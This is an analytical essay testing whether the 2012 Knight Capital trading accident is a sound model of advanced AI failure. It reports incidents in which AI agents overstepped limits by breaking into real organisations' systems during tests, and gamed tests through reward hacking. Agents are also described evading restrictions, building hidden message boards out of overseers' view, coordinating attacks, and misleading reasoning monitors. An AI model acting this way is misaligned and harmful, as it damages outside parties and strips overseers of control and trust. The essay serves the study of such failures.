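# Where the Knight Capital analogy fails as a model of advanced AI failure

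## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was a stockbroker and trading firm with its main operations in Jersey City, New Jersey. In 2011 and 2012 its trading, for itself and for customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation caused one of its systems to send millions of orders that no customer had asked for. In about 45 minutes the firm took on billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and it lost more than $460 million closing them. Knight needed emergency finance to survive, and in July 2013 it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

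Programmers tell the story as a lesson in releasing software carefully. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as a small example of automation failing faster than people can react. Whether the AI comparison is sound depends on what failed at Knight and why the failure lasted as long as it did.

The best evidence is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order has limits as an accident report. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argue in *Preventing Crashes* that firms see enforcement orders as punishment and cooperate only as far as they must. They would prefer something like the US investigators of air crashes, whose job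 is to improve safety rather than to discipline. The SEC's findings describe the code precisely but give much less detail about what Knight's staff were thinking.

### The router and the reused flag

An order router is software that splits a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller ones (child orders) and sends them to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares are available at each. Knight's router, SMARS, handled one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A router needs a running count of the shares it has already bought or sold so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

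SMARS contained order-handling code called Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an account based on public sources and second- or third-hand reports from insiders, Knight traders used Power Peg to hold an offer open at a fixed price. Each time somebody took the offer, the code renewed it, until the total reached a set number of shares. If that is right, Power Peg was designed to keep repeating an offer, and only the share count stopped it.

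Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 its programmers wanted the share-counting function for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps. This disconnected Power Peg from the count, and they did not retest it. The fault had no effect for seven years because nobody used Power Peg.

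The New York Stock Exchange then announced the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. To let the router identify eligible orders, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order, which had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would activate only the new code.

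According to the SEC, Knight's staff installed the update in stages on the eight SMARS servers from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. *The Knight Capital Disaster* instead attributes the error to a script that skipped a machine that was down for maintenance and then reported success. It also says there were ten servers, so the SEC's account deserves more trust on the details. In both accounts, Knight released the software without confirming that every server had received it.

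### One order that never ended

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares at about $20 each, and the order carries the reused flag and goes to the eighth server, which is missing the update. Power Peg then starts sending child orders for 100 shares each.

If the count were still in its original place, the total would rise by 100 after each purchase, and the code would stop at 1,000, the size of the parent order. In 2012 the first ten child orders still fill the customer's order for 1,000 shares, and another part of Knight's system records the parent order as complete. But that record does not reach SMARS, and the count no longer reaches Power Peg, so the condition for stopping is never met. The router keeps sending child orders. No customer ordered these extra shares, so they belong to Knight. After 10,000 child orders, the firm has spent about $20 million on an order for $20,000 worth of stock.

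The real numbers were of this kind. Only 212 parent orders went through the defective code. They produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That comes to nearly 1.9 million shares for each parent order, in trades of about 100 shares, at an average of roughly 1,500 trades a second. (The SEC's press release speaks of 4 million orders; the settlement order counts millions of orders and 4 million executions.)

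Some of the customers were buying and others selling, so Knight ended up with both long and short positions. It was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which it owned and would have to sell, and net short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, which it had sold without owning and would have to buy. Its own trading had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the episode, and the price moved by more than ten per cent. Knight first reported a loss of about $440 million before tax, in a statement carried by Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*. The SEC later put the loss at over $460 million.

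Nothing in this sequence required sophisticated software. Mary Schapiro (2012), then chair of the SEC, attributed the accident to "basic technology 101 issues" in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*. She distinguished such faults from the wider debate about whether high-speed markets had become too complex.

### The warnings and the failed repair

The first signs of the fault came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when SMARS began processing a separate batch of pre-market orders. An internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", and by 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. According to the SEC, staff "generally did not review" messages of this type when they arrived, and Knight had not designed them as alerts. Nobody acted on the e-mails before the open or used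 them afterwards to find the fault. Later retellings describe them as unread, which goes further than the SEC's wording.

Once the market opened, the unwanted shares built up in an internal holding account. The account's $2 million limit was not linked to any automatic control. Senior staff saw the position growing. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also ran late in heavy trading, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The holding account collected positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the unwanted shares came from.

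Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS but had very few checks on the orders that came out. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault quickly, since 212 orders went in and millions came out, but Knight had no control that did this. It limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction.

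Knight also had no procedure for serious incidents. The response fell mainly to the technology team, who searched for the fault while the system kept trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they first suspected new trading algorithms and switched those off, and only later traced the trouble to SMARS. They then tried the standard remedy for a bad release, reverting to the previous version, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

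This repair made the problem worse. On those seven machines, only the new code had kept flagged orders away from Power Peg. Once it was removed, further parent orders activated the old code there too, and the fault spread from one server to the others. The team had reasonably suspected the new program because the trouble began the day it went live, but they did not know that the previous version was itself broken.

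Accounts differ on how harshly to judge Knight. The SEC concluded that either double-checking the installation or properly monitoring the e-mails could have averted the accident. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post published later the same month as the SEC's findings, warns against this way of reasoning. It cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that listing what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The warning is fair for the e-mails, which stand out only in hindsight. It applies less to the missing controls, because Knight already had reason to suspect the risk. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous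 orders.

### How the orders stopped

The SEC order refers to the time by which "Knight stopped sending the orders" but does not explain how the firm stopped them, and other accounts disagree about how it did.

Sources disagree on whether Knight halted its own trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), written the day after the accident and before the cause was public, reported that Knight disabled the faulty algorithm by 10:15. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives the same time and says that the firm used a kill switch, which disconnects a whole system at once. However, a Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), cited unnamed sources who said that exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

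It is also uncertain when the rogue trading ended. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reported a New York Times analysis showing that trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. The research firm Nanex, in an analysis of market data reposted by the pseudonymous financial blogger Durden, put the end of the rogue trading just before 10:00. The SEC's findings contradicted Nanex's theory that Knight had released its test software by mistake, but Nanex's timing agrees with the volume figures. Most of the rogue trading therefore probably ended around 10:00, and the commonly cited 45 minutes may run until the last orders ceased or until Knight shut down its trading altogether.

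The accounts agree that people stopped the orders, at Knight or at the exchange or both, and that this took about half an hour or more. The delay baffled traders at other firms, who told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a trading firm normally has a command that halts everything at once. An executive at Citadel, a competitor, told the trade publication Markets Media that Knight's kill switch must have been missing or broken. HuffPost's *The Meltdown of Knight Capital*, a book review and so a weak source, attributes the delay to the absence of the chief executive, who was having a knee operation that week, and says that nobody else had the authority to stop trading. Clearfield and colleagues point to a rule that requires some brokers to quote prices continuously, which makes firms reluctant to stop when they only suspect a fault, but they offer no evidence that it influenced anyone at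 Knight. The best-supported explanation is the SEC's finding that the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### A test for analogies

Any two events resemble each other in some way, so a resemblance between Knight's router and an AI system proves little by itself. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. A shared feature supports a conclusion about the second case only if it helped cause the outcome in the first. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha asks whoever draws the analogy to state that causal link and check that no known difference breaks it in the new case.

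Some features of the Knight case are clearly irrelevant to AI failure. Knight traded shares, as some AI systems do, but nothing about shares caused the count of filled orders to go missing. Speed is relevant, but only where no automatic check limits the damage. At 1,500 trades a second, half an hour of confusion was ruinous, but Knight would have lost little if a check had cut the router off after the first few thousand trades. An argument that applies the lesson about speed to AI also has to assume that the AI system lacks such a check.

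Four features of the case plainly shaped the outcome, and a comparison with advanced AI has to hold up on each of them:

- The origin of the fault. Knight's came from an installation error and a piece of dead code that ran as its programmers had left it.
- The response to correction. Knight's repair failed because staff restored the wrong version, and the question is whether an AI system's failure would react to a repair in the same passive way.
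- The limits on damage, meaning whatever caps the harm if nobody intervenes in time.
- The ability to halt, which includes having a switch that works, someone with the authority to use it, and enough understanding of the trouble to decide that they should.

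## The case for Knight as a model of AI failure

People who cite the Knight accident as a warning about AI emphasize how simple the router was. It had no aims or understanding, yet it lost Knight more than $10 million a minute. They argue that an AI system can do great harm without being clever or hostile if it acts faster than people can follow, has direct access to something valuable, and has no check that would stop it.

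### Harm without intelligence

An essay on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss large questions, makes the argument in its simplest form. It argues that machines are dangerous because they are mindless, and dismisses the fear that they will outgrow their makers. Software that cannot question its own actions or understand its surroundings will repeat a mistake until somebody stops it. The essay therefore calls Knight a "preview of the dangers of autonomous software" and describes the 45 minutes the failure lasted as "an eternity in computer time". Knight lost only money, but software is also taking over military and social processes, where the same sort of mistake would do more harm.

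The essay attributes the orders to a bug in the newly installed program, but the SEC traced them to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, because the damage came from a program that nobody meant to run.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) make narrower use of the case in *Deployment corrections*, a paper on what a developer should do when an AI model already in public use turns out to be dangerous. They mention Knight in one sentence, alongside a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, as evidence that automated systems can fail too quickly for people to keep up. Finance and nuclear power have dealt with fast failures for decades, and they propose that AI developers borrow automatic shutdown mechanisms from both. Their examples in 2023 were models such as GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. AI agents, which are models that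 use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have since come into ordinary use. This makes the Knight comparison closer, because an agent, like Knight's router, acts directly on outside systems.

The AI system most similar to Knight's router is an agent that trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security analysis of academic designs for such agents, calls Knight "a robustness failure with no attacker". According to the analysis, none of the designs describes a kill switch or a pre-trade limit (an automatic block on oversized orders) outside the language model. But a US broker that used one of these designs would have to add such checks under the SEC's market access rule, which the agency first enforced against Knight.

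The argument fits a wider view of AI accidents in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and it makes developers and deployers responsible for preventing accidents. It recommends existing engineering methods, including fail-safes, monitoring, reversible actions and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. It rejects human approval of every action, because either people would approve actions without really checking them or companies that required approval would lose to less careful competitors. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs it, and people keep control of the whole system.

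Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. Knight makes this less reassuring, because SMARS had carried its fault for seven years without trouble, and its good record was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

They also separate accidents from misalignment, in which a system follows its design or instructions, but these don't capture what its makers wanted. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. The Knight comparison belongs with accidents, so its value for AI depends partly on how cleanly real failures can be sorted into these two categories.

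### The 98 per cent figure

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to put the argument into numbers. They write the expected loss from a system as a product:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. The formula is useful because it separates two remedies: a firm can make failures rarer or stop them from turning into harm. Halving either probability halves the expected loss. Weak controls like Knight's appear as a high P(H | F, A).

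The problems begin when the paper applies its formula to Knight. It sets $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and solves for P(F) to get about 0.98, which it describes as "near-certain failure risk in the deployment process".

An expected loss is an average over all of a firm's software releases, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. Knight's $440 million loss came from a single release. The same method would imply that a fire that destroyed a $300,000 house had been certain, because the loss divided by the value of the house is one.

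The result depends on how many other releases Knight made. If Knight had made 1,000 comparable releases and only this one failed, the average loss would be $440,000 per release, and the same equation would give a failure probability of about 0.1 per cent. With 100 releases, it would give about 1 per cent. It gives 98 per cent only if the August 2012 release was the only one Knight ever made. Srivastava and Sah list the total number of deployments from which the accidents come among the data needed for a proper test of their framework.

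The other inputs are doubtful too. The 0.9 is a rating of how automated the router was, but the paper uses it as the probability that a failure causes harm. In the paper's own example about credit applications, an automation level of 0.9 goes with a probability of 0.85. The $500 million is an estimate of Knight's maximum exposure, but the formula requires an average. Replacing Knight's first estimate of its loss with the SEC's figure of $460 million gives a failure probability of 102 per cent.

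Several practical conclusions rest on the 98 per cent failure probability. One is that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million and better testing would have cut it to $45 million. Another is that controls costing $1–5 million a year would repay their cost many times over. At a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is only $450,000 per release, and the value of such controls depends on how many releases a firm makes. The case for controls at Knight holds without the inflated figure, because a firm has good reason to guard against even an unlikely loss that would destroy it.

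### Deployment discipline

The lesson writers most often draw from Knight is deployment discipline, meaning the checks made when software goes live: review by a second person, verification on every machine, removal of dead code and a tested way to restore the previous version. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give much the same list and add sorting alerts promptly.

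They also claim that the failure at Knight, like those in five other disasters, is "identical in structure" to an AI agent acting on a document that somebody has tampered with. From this they derive a rule that no system should take a consequential action on a single unverified input. The rule fits the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software relied on one sensor, better than it fits Knight, where the customers' orders were genuine and the router lacked a count of the shares it had already traded. The list of checks applies to AI better than the rule does.

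Several of these checks already have counterparts in use for AI agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) some that it adopted before and after failures in its own testing. The table combines them with the proposals of O'Brien and colleagues and of Narayanan and Kapoor.

| What Knight lacked | Counterpart for an AI agent |
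|---|---|
| Confirmation that all eight servers had the update | A check before every test that the agent's environment is sealed off as intended |
| Removal of Power Peg, which other software could still call | Removal of tools, accounts and permissions that the task does not require |
| A second technician's review of the installation | Review of changes to the agent's environment before they take effect |
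| A trial of the new code on a few live orders | Release to a few users or for low-stakes tasks first, with a cap on the rate of use |
| Alerts that obliged somebody to act | A monitor that blocks a dangerous action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| A previous version that was safe to restore | A saved earlier version of the model |

Knight installed its update in stages over several days, but the trading scheme that used the flag did not begin until 1 August, so the stages tested very little. A gradual release of an AI agent is likewise informative only if early users give it the kinds of task that could go wrong.

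Rollback has a similar limitation. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of its models after signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, and returned to a version saved before the model had learned the behaviour. That worked because the fault was in the model. An agent also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, and a developer who restores an old model but leaves those unchanged could repeat Knight's mistake of reverting one part of a system when the fault is in another. Restoring a model also doesn't undo actions it has already taken.

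People can also defeat a formal check. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than a tenth of the tasks.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

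Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, provided a real test of the comparison with Knight. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

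Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic's instructions to the model said it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments. Neither company noticed. While searching for the flag, the models reached real systems and attacked them. In the most serious case, they gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything.

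Much of this resembles the SEC's account of Knight. The system was not set up as everyone assumed, nobody checked it, and nobody examined the records that would have exposed the error. Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also treated the incidents as a failure of containment, in which 30-year-old security principles still decide the outcome. His firm has a commercial interest in that view because it sells security products, but Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the attacks.

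Speed, however, played little part. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene many times, and the earliest of the six went undiscovered for about three months. Access to real systems and weak controls were enough to cause the failures. This supports the claim that ordinary carelessness can cause an AI failure, but it weakens the claim that the danger lies in machines acting faster than people can respond.

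The review also gives the kind of denominator that the 98 per cent calculation lacks. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But finding the chance that an open connection leads to an attack would require counting only the runs in which the connection was actually open.

### One error, different responses

Knight's failed repair showed that the same faulty configuration produced the same behaviour on every machine, whereas three models at Anthropic responded in three different ways to the same kind of configuration error.

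Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, accounted for four of the six runs. In each, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was a real company, but it carried on. Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on a public registry. It wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. It published the software, and 15 outside systems ran it. The third, an unreleased research model, also broke into a company's system but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

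Anthropic warned in July that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. It said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

Further tests overturned part of the July account. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It no longer described the incidents as mainly operational and found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which favoured evidence that the environment was simulated, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. These are the company's own findings, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate.

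The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that judgement in about 1 per cent of cases. The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

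The research model's decision to stop its attack may have been "a lucky outcome". When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

A later simulation comes closer to a controlled comparison. Anthropic gave several models a misconfigured exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation, but they suggest that the harm from a configuration error depends heavily on which model is running.

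The four incidents still support deployment discipline as a means of prevention, since Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But a lapse in that discipline explains them less well. Knight's engineers could have predicted the router's behaviour from the code on each server and the orders it received. An AI developer can verify every setting and still not know what the model will do if one of them turns out to be wrong, and Anthropic's tests before release had not covered that situation. The incidents also fall on both sides of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between accidents and misalignment, because an accident in the set-up exposed faults in how the models behaved.

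Monitoring also differed. Knight's error messages were accurate, but the firm failed to use them. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run ends, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated misled them too. Separate monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

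## The case against: a bug does not pursue a goal

The main argument against the comparison is that Knight's router had no reason to keep trading if someone tried to stop it. Some researchers expect that a capable AI system with the wrong goal would have reasons to keep going and to prevent people from interfering. If they are right, its failure would be a different kind of failure from a malfunction like Knight's.

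### Reasons to avoid correction

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the argument about systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, engineering or persuasion, and that plan using a model of the world good enough to predict what power over people would bring. Such a system will do better at almost any task if it has more money, computing power or information, and if it keeps running with its aim unchanged. So almost any aim its developers did not intend gives it a reason to gain resources and avoid correction.

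Very different final goals can lead to the same intermediate ones, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or have humanlike desires.

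Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage "remains passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it. Knight's accident was passive in this sense. The router acquired $3.5 billion worth of shares, but nothing in its code used them or hid the fault.

The argument has weak points, and Bales and colleagues say it is meant to be plausible rather than conclusive. A system whose goal is to do nothing, for example, has no use for resources. One critic they discuss, Salib, argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Another, Goertzel, points out that safety depends on the goals real systems acquire, and training may produce goals that are not typical of goals in general. Drexler argues that developers can build advanced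 systems without goals of the relevant kind. Bales and colleagues conclude that both sides should pay more attention to the aims future systems are likely to have, which makes evidence from real systems especially valuable.

### Deterministic, written or indifferent to correction

People who say that AI is unlike ordinary software often run three contrasts together. The most familiar is that ordinary software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, while AI is not. This matters least. A language model uses fixed arithmetic to give each possible next word a score, z. The program running the model then usually picks a word at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

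P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidate words, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first a 73 per cent chance of being picked. At a temperature of 0.1 its chance exceeds 99.99 per cent, and as T approaches zero the program picks the top word every time. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the model is then as deterministic as Knight's router. But that would not make its behaviour in a new situation much easier to foresee, or make a harmful plan any safer.

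It matters more whether people wrote the behaviour or the system learned it. A programmer could find where Knight had moved the share-counting code in 2005, see why Power Peg never stopped, and delete Power Peg. Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, they let the model attempt tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

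Bales and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a system trained on a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. Or they may reward the right thing in too narrow a range of situations. One system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. The developer has to train such behaviour away and then test whether it has gone, because neither fault is a piece of code that somebody can delete.

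Whether a system's behaviour was learned or programmed does not determine whether it resists correction. An image classifier learns its behaviour but does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off, whereas a programmer can write a computer worm that reinstalls itself after removal. The most important distinction is therefore whether a system responds to attempts to correct it. A goal-directed system selects actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes them when something blocks them. Knight's router did this to a small degree, since it sent orders elsewhere when one exchange had too few shares, but it could choose only among the venues and rules its programmers had given it.

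Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while AI agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path that nobody wants. But Knight's router also carried on, which made the fault so expensive, so carrying on is not enough to set agents apart. One of Raghavan and Schneier's own examples suggests a better test, which is whether the system finds a new action to get past an obstacle. An agent asked to book a place in a full gym class found a way to cancel other people's reservations. Power Peg only repeated an action that its programmers had specified.

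### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from OpenAI, which published the fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On the same day two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had already deactivated the model chiefly responsible, so they could not replay its runs the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

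OpenAI had not given many of the agents internet access or any way to contact one another. During training in May and June, these agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages on an improvised message board. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

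Rebuilding the service also unintentionally wiped the message board. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed as a shared channel or why it mattered. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was complete, agents had created a new board by a different method and regained internet access.

Over the following days, agents that were stuck on their test questions looked for answers elsewhere. They entered Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the outside investigators found that roughly 700 agents, all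 meant to work in isolation, had coordinated.

Knight's rollback also failed because staff had misread the fault, but restoring the right version would have ended the problem. At OpenAI, the repair removed a channel the agents were using, but they still had a use for one and made another. To prevent that, the security team would have had to close every route the agents could find or change what the agents were trying to achieve.

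The episode shows that the agents replaced a blocked method with a new one, which Knight's router could not do. It doesn't show that they resisted correction, because OpenAI wiped the board by accident and doesn't report that the agents knew why it was gone.

Other behaviour fits Carlsmith's argument more closely. Some agents stopped working on their own questions and began to gather access and information that might help the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Nobody had given these agents the aim of acquiring access for its own sake. They sought it because they had the narrow aim of passing a test, as instrumental convergence would predict.

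The attack was also much slower than Knight's 1,500 trades a second. In an analysis cited by The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. The harm came much more from agents building on one another's discoveries than from the number of actions.

Both systems kept going after they should have stopped, so in this respect the two cases are closer than the argument about goals suggests. Power Peg kept trading after it had filled the customer's order. Most of the OpenAI agents kept working after they had obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read about the public version of the test and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra effort did nothing for their scores. Unlike Power Peg, the agents continued because of a mistaken inference,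 which led them to try new methods rather than repeat an old one.

### Evidence that the agents learned it

OpenAI used other AI models to review the reasoning its agents had written during training. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. The rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose during a run. OpenAI believes the communication began as a generalisation from other exercises in which it had trained agents to work together. If so, a habit that was useful in one setting persisted in another, as in the case of the shields.

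OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. It had also tuned its monitoring to look for the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. A model that becomes more capable during training will also get better at finding unauthorised channels, even if nothing rewards it for using them. The rising rates are strong evidence that the behaviour developed in training, but weaker evidence about which part of training produced it.

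What set the behaviour off is clearer. The test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one from the rest:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of the gap may be due to time, since an agent that solves its task quickly has little opportunity to find a message board. But random malfunctions would have been spread much more evenly across the tasks. The agents mostly went out of bounds when the permitted approach failed, and OpenAI found that those using the most reasoning effort drove the incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar in a hacking test it had accidentally made impossible. The model being tested ran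 code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

Agents running the same model did not all behave alike. Some read the message board and refused to take part. One paused because it judged an attack on Hugging Face to be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents were passing aims to one another, so a failure could spread in a way that it cannot in a router.

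METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. Nobody can yet determine an agent's reasons by inspecting the trained model, so investigators depend largely on what the agents write about their own reasoning.

### What the incident leaves open

The simplest reply is that this was reward hacking on a task OpenAI had assigned, and that it shows no general drive for power. The test asked the models to break into software, so they were already hacking when they went too far. In its first public statement, in July 2026, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". That description is probably right, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, whose argument never depended on a system valuing power for its own sake. It does suggest a limit on the danger, because an agent with a narrow aim may stop once it has what it was looking for,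 though the agents' mistake about the scoring shows how unreliable that limit can be.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had also run them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. In a later experiment, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This counts against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's remark, quoted in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), that AI models are "ultimately uncontrollable". But if customers run a hundred times as many comparable tasks as the testers did, a hundredfold reduction in the rate per task leaves the expected number of attacks unchanged. Kahn and Forlini also report that the same unreleased model had escaped from its test environment on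 other occasions, though without entering another company's systems, so the problem was not limited to one test.

Hugging Face halted the agents' intrusion into its systems, and on 19 July OpenAI began shutting down the test runs. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this, and a system that people can switch off in the ordinary way is like Knight's router in that respect. In experiments on shutdown, however, researchers have found that some models interfere with the mechanism for switching them off so that they can finish a task, though critics object that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing or shutting down took priority.

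Souly, Kirk and colleagues report evidence on the other side in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage AI safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are much less capable than the models of 2026. The result suggests that not all AI models are hostile to oversight, but it provides little evidence about models stuck on impossible tasks, where the trouble at OpenAI was concentrated.

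### Testing a system that can recognise a test

A test of Knight's router would have been easy to trust. If the programmers had sent Power Peg an order for 1,000 shares in 2005, after they moved the share count, it would have kept sending orders past 1,000 shares, as it did seven years later. The code could not distinguish a test order from a real one. Ordinary software behaves differently under test only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

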